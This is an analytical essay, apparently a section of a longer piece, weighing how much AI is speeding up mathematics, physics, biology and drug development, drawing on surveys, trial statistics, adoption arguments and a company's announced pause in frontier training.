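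In *What the Machine Invented*, Ying Xie (2026) looked for new ideas on a larger scale. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of problems. Xie used AI to read the work on 38 of the best-known groups and compare it with earlier literature. Xie found new devices and many new combinations of old ones, but no foundational theory comparable to the great conceptual inventions of modern geometry. At least one of the devices was reusable, since Xie used a lemma from a paper about simple electronic circuits three layers deep to obtain a theorem about circuits of any fixed depth.

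This is some evidence that AI is better at combining ideas than at inventing frameworks, but Xie looked only at proofs for problems people had already stated. A new framework is often valuable because it raises questions nobody had asked, and mathematicians may take decades to recognise that value. Tao argued in an October lecture, reported in The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, that solving problems is only a means to broader ends.

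The results show that mathematicians could do more with their existing ideas than they had believed. Many had assumed that the Riemann hypothesis would need a new theory. If it turns out not to need one, experts in other fields may also be misjudging how close a solution is, at least where people can find it by thinking.

#### How much faster mathematics is moving

From 2000 to 2025, mathematicians solved one of the seven Millennium problems. In 2026, they and AI systems solved two more and half of another. Going from one in 26 years to two in one year is about a fiftyfold increase in the rate, but the numbers are tiny, and a list of famous problems eventually runs out.

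Translating known proofs into Lean gives another measure. Buzzard began translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2024, with five years of funding. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), Claude completed the project in eleven days. Five years is about 170 times as long, ignoring the work Buzzard's team had already done. Both figures are far above ten, but they concern the parts of mathematics that AI does best.

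Checking has become a larger share of the work. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a tool called OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, although the main conclusions survived. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team at Cambridge found different proofs in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code. The team's leader thinks the code is right. A reader who wants to know why the theorem is true has to start from the code or find a mathematician who has done so.

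### Physics without new experiments

Witten doubts that the Yang–Mills proof will change how physicists work, because they already trusted the theory. He would expect more from a proof of the mass gap, which could help explain why quarks bind into protons and neutrons. But he knows of nothing like Balaban's work that an AI could build on to prove it, and guesses that such a proof is "pretty far off".

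Some physicists think even the existence proof achieves less than it seems to. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit denies that the proof solves half of the prize problem, and he sees in it few of the new ideas he thinks the subject needs.

AI faces a different difficulty in quantum gravity, the attempt to reconcile quantum mechanics with general relativity. Kevin Goldstein, a theorist in Johannesburg quoted in Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, expects the world's best theoretical physicists to be machines within five years. But he thinks a theory of quantum gravity is unlikely soon, because experimenters can't reach the energies involved. The Yang–Mills problem also had a fixed target and clear criteria for success, as his colleague Vishnu Jejjala points out, while quantum gravity has no agreed statement to prove.

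An AI might still find a theory so much simpler than its rivals that physicists accept it without new experiments, or find a way to test a theory with existing data. Einstein did the latter when he checked general relativity against a known anomaly in Mercury's orbit. But if several consistent theories fit all existing measurements, more thinking cannot show which one is true.

### Fields with plenty of data and quick tests

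In chemistry and molecular biology, AI has done best where researchers had already collected a lot of data. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Working out one shape in a laboratory could take months or years. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 shapes that experimenters had measured over half a century, and within two years it had predicted more than 200 million others. Few other parts of biology have such a large and tidy collection of data.

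For most scientists, AI is still an assistant. In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI every day, and they said it saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. Someone who works 45 hours a week and puts all seven back into research gets about 18 percent more done (45/38), far less than a tenfold increase.

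People can also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, 16 experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. AI tools have improved a lot since, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

About 41 percent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when the early stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing and checking. This is the weak-links argument applied to laboratory work. A chemist who used to have ten ideas a month and could test five may now have forty and still be able to test only about five.

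The thirty-five untested ideas still have some value. If AI can pick the best five of forty to test, the same laboratory work will produce better results. How much better depends on how well anyone can judge an idea before testing it, and in biology even experts often guess wrong.

AI may also affect which questions scientists ask. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But work that used AI covered a 4.63 percent narrower range of topics, measured by how widely papers spread on a map that placed those with similar meanings close together. Papers that built on the same AI-assisted work also engaged with one another 22 percent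 less.

Hao and colleagues think AI draws researchers towards questions with plenty of data, which are usually already being studied. Ambitious young scientists have good reason to follow, because work on these questions brings papers and citations. If many do, AI will speed up work on established topics while fewer people start new ones. Stanford saw the same danger in large, peer-reviewed science.

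However, the 4.63 percent narrowing is small. The productivity gap probably exaggerates how much AI helps a scientist's career, because energetic and well-funded scientists are likely to adopt new tools first. Most of the papers came out before AI could do much more than find patterns in data. A system that can propose its own experiments might widen the range of topics, especially if someone asks it to.

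### From a target to a drug

Take an ordinary new pill for a disease in which researchers have already identified a protein to act on, called the target. Paul and colleagues (2010), in *How to improve R&D productivity*, gave these typical times:

| Stage | Typical time | How far AI could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Find molecules that act on the target | 1 year | To weeks |
| Develop the most promising ones | 1.5 years | To months |
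| Refine a single molecule | 2 years | To months |
| Test its safety in the laboratory and in animals | 1 year | A little, by ruling out toxic molecules earlier |
| Phase 1: test safety and dose in a small group of people | 1.5 years | A little |
| Phase 2: see whether it works in some hundreds of patients | 2.5 years | Somewhat, by finding suitable patients sooner |
| Phase 3: confirm this in a large trial | 2.5 years | Somewhat, in the same way |
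| Regulators' review and launch | 1.5 years | By perhaps half, if regulators allow it |

The total is 13.5 years. The last column is a rough judgement, but the result doesn't depend much on the details. If AI made the first three stages instant and halved the last, the drug would still take about 8.3 years, which is only 1.6 times faster.

The early stages of drug development have already sped up. Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, chose a target for a fatal lung disease and had a molecule ready for safety testing in about 18 months. In June 2025 it published results for the drug, rentosertib, from a 12-week trial of 71 patients. The results were encouraging, but a trial that small and short can't show whether patients live longer.

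#### Better drugs and shorter trials

Most drugs that reach human trials fail. On Paul and colleagues' figures, 54 percent pass phase 1, 34 percent of those pass phase 2, 70 percent of those pass phase 3, and regulators approve 91 percent of those, so a drug entering trials has about a 12 percent chance of approval. If AI chose targets so well that twice as many drugs passed phase 2, the same number of drugs entering trials would yield twice as many new medicines, even though no single drug would reach patients sooner. AI could therefore increase the number of new treatments per year much more than it shortens the wait for each one.

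More effective drugs also need smaller trials. Under a common rule of thumb, each group in a trial needs about 16/*d*² patients, where *d* is the average benefit divided by the natural variation between patients. A drug with a small effect (*d* = 0.2) needs about 400 patients in each group, while one with a large effect (*d* = 0.8) needs about 25.

The leukaemia drug imatinib is a real example. Doctors gave it to the first patients in June 1998. Blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 early-stage patients who took an adequate dose. American regulators approved it in May 2001, after only a ten-week review. Going from first patient to approval took less than three years, compared with eight for the typical drug above. But the work before the trials was slow. Researchers had noticed the abnormal chromosome behind the disease in 1960, and chemists at Ciba-Geigy had made the molecule in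 1992, six years before any patient took it. AI could probably have saved much of that time.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so it takes a long time to find out whether they work at all. He points to the coronavirus vaccines as evidence that regulators can move quickly when a treatment clearly works.

Safety testing is harder to speed up. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand, doctors need to treat about 3,000 people, however well the drug works. If a harm takes five years to appear, detecting it takes at least that long. Regulators could approve a drug before then and keep monitoring its users, as they did with imatinib, but patients would bear more of the risk.

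#### Waiting for cells and animals

Biologists also have to wait on experiments well before the trials begin. Human cells in a dish divide about once a day. A mouse is pregnant for about 20 days, and a study of how a drug affects its lifespan takes two or three years. Niko McCarty argues in *Levers for Biological Progress* (2025), an essay for Asimov Press, that AI won't speed up biology nearly as much as it could unless experiments become faster and cheaper and biologists find better ways to measure what happens inside cells.

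Amodei's forecast already allows for limits of this kind. He lists the speed of the outside world, missing data, the complexity of some systems, laws and habits that people won't change, and the laws of physics. He is optimistic because he thinks intelligence finds ways around most of these over time. For example, AI might design better instruments, or grow human tissue for tests that predict a patient's reaction more reliably than tests on mice do.

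McCarty and Amodei therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both think progress in biology depends on tools, and Amodei expects AI to invent them. But biologists have to build and test a new tool before they can trust it. Suppose AI needs three years to produce a good substitute for animal experiments, and scientists need another three to show that the substitute predicts what happens in patients. Nearly all of the acceleration would then have to fit into the last four years of Amodei's decade.

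### Adoption and understanding

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people to use those products and reorganise their work around them. Each stage has its own pace, and the last is usually the slowest.

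Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity. At first, owners replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor, which helped little. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work, but that required new skills and often a new factory.

Organisations have another reason to move slowly when mistakes can kill people. Epic, an American maker of hospital software, sold a tool to warn doctors of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When independent researchers tested it at a hospital, it missed about two thirds of cases. Hospitals that know of this result will want to test the next tool themselves, even if its maker says it works well.

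Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that having used AI is different from depending on it. In 2024, about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

One reply is that a future AI that could do a whole job might fit into an organisation much as a new remote worker does, without the firm having to rebuild its offices. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the difficulty to remain, because much of what makes a worker useful is unwritten knowledge about the firm, and someone still has to answer for mistakes.

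Science can also advance faster than people adopt its discoveries. Even if most hospitals are slow to use a discovery, the people who made it can still build on it. And some inventions matter even if only a few people adopt them. One government with a new weapon could change the lives of people who have never used AI. So slow adoption is a strong reason to doubt that daily life will see a century of change in ten years, but a much weaker reason to doubt the dangers that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe.

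#### Whether AI could slow science

Narayanan and Kapoor's *Could AI slow science?* (2025) makes a bolder argument from the fact that progress has not kept up with the number of papers. If the number of papers isn't what limits progress, helping scientists write more of them is like adding lanes to a road when the delay is at a toll booth. The extra papers also take up readers' and reviewers' time.

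AI introduces errors of its own. In earlier work, Kapoor and Narayanan found 294 papers in 17 fields that overstated the accuracy of machine-learning models because information from the test data had leaked into the training data. Similarly, a student who sees the exam questions in advance gets a misleadingly high mark.

Their deepest worry is that accurate predictions could replace understanding. Ancient astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' positions quite well by adding epicycles, smaller circles on top of the main ones. A powerful AI might have helped them add more circles and so delayed the discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun.

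The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a good test of this worry. For a few days mathematicians had a certified theorem and hardly any idea why it was true. Within twelve days of the announcement, they had a much shorter proof, a 15-step explanation and a six-page account of one part. AI helped with at least two of the three. In mathematics, AI seems able to help people understand what it discovers.

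Mathematicians have an advantage here because their proof already contained the explanation, and they only had to extract it. A model that predicts which patients will respond to a drug may contain nothing a doctor would recognise as a reason. Even mathematicians still choose which proofs to explain. They worked hard on the most famous proof in the world, but hundreds of others came out in October, and few will get the same attention.

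#### What the economy shows so far

If AI were already transforming most work, economists should see it in output figures. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent. Most of the money goes on imported equipment, which adds to other countries' output. Including the accompanying stock market boom brings the gain to about 0.6 percent. Furman calls the signs that AI has made the economy more productive "debatable and not large".

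These numbers fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account well, since Furman published them in the same month that AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. But they are a poor measure of the pace of science, because discoveries raise output only once someone puts them to use. Electricity also had little effect on productivity in its first decades, so a small effect now doesn't rule out a large one later.

### Slowing down on purpose

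People can also choose to go slower. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast makes an exception for a world in which people agree to slow down, and in late 2026 one leading company tried something similar on its own.

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues. The company will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

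The AI Futures Project, which makes detailed forecasts of AI development, estimated the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026). Its median estimate was that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, about a seventeenth of the six weeks. The effect might be so small because Anthropic's researchers can prepare better experiments while they wait, and other companies don't have to wait at all.

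A delay by every leading company would postpone more, especially if it covered research as well as training. But the companies would need an agreement they all trusted, and that agreement would become harder to keep as research sped up, because each company would lose more progress for every day it waited.
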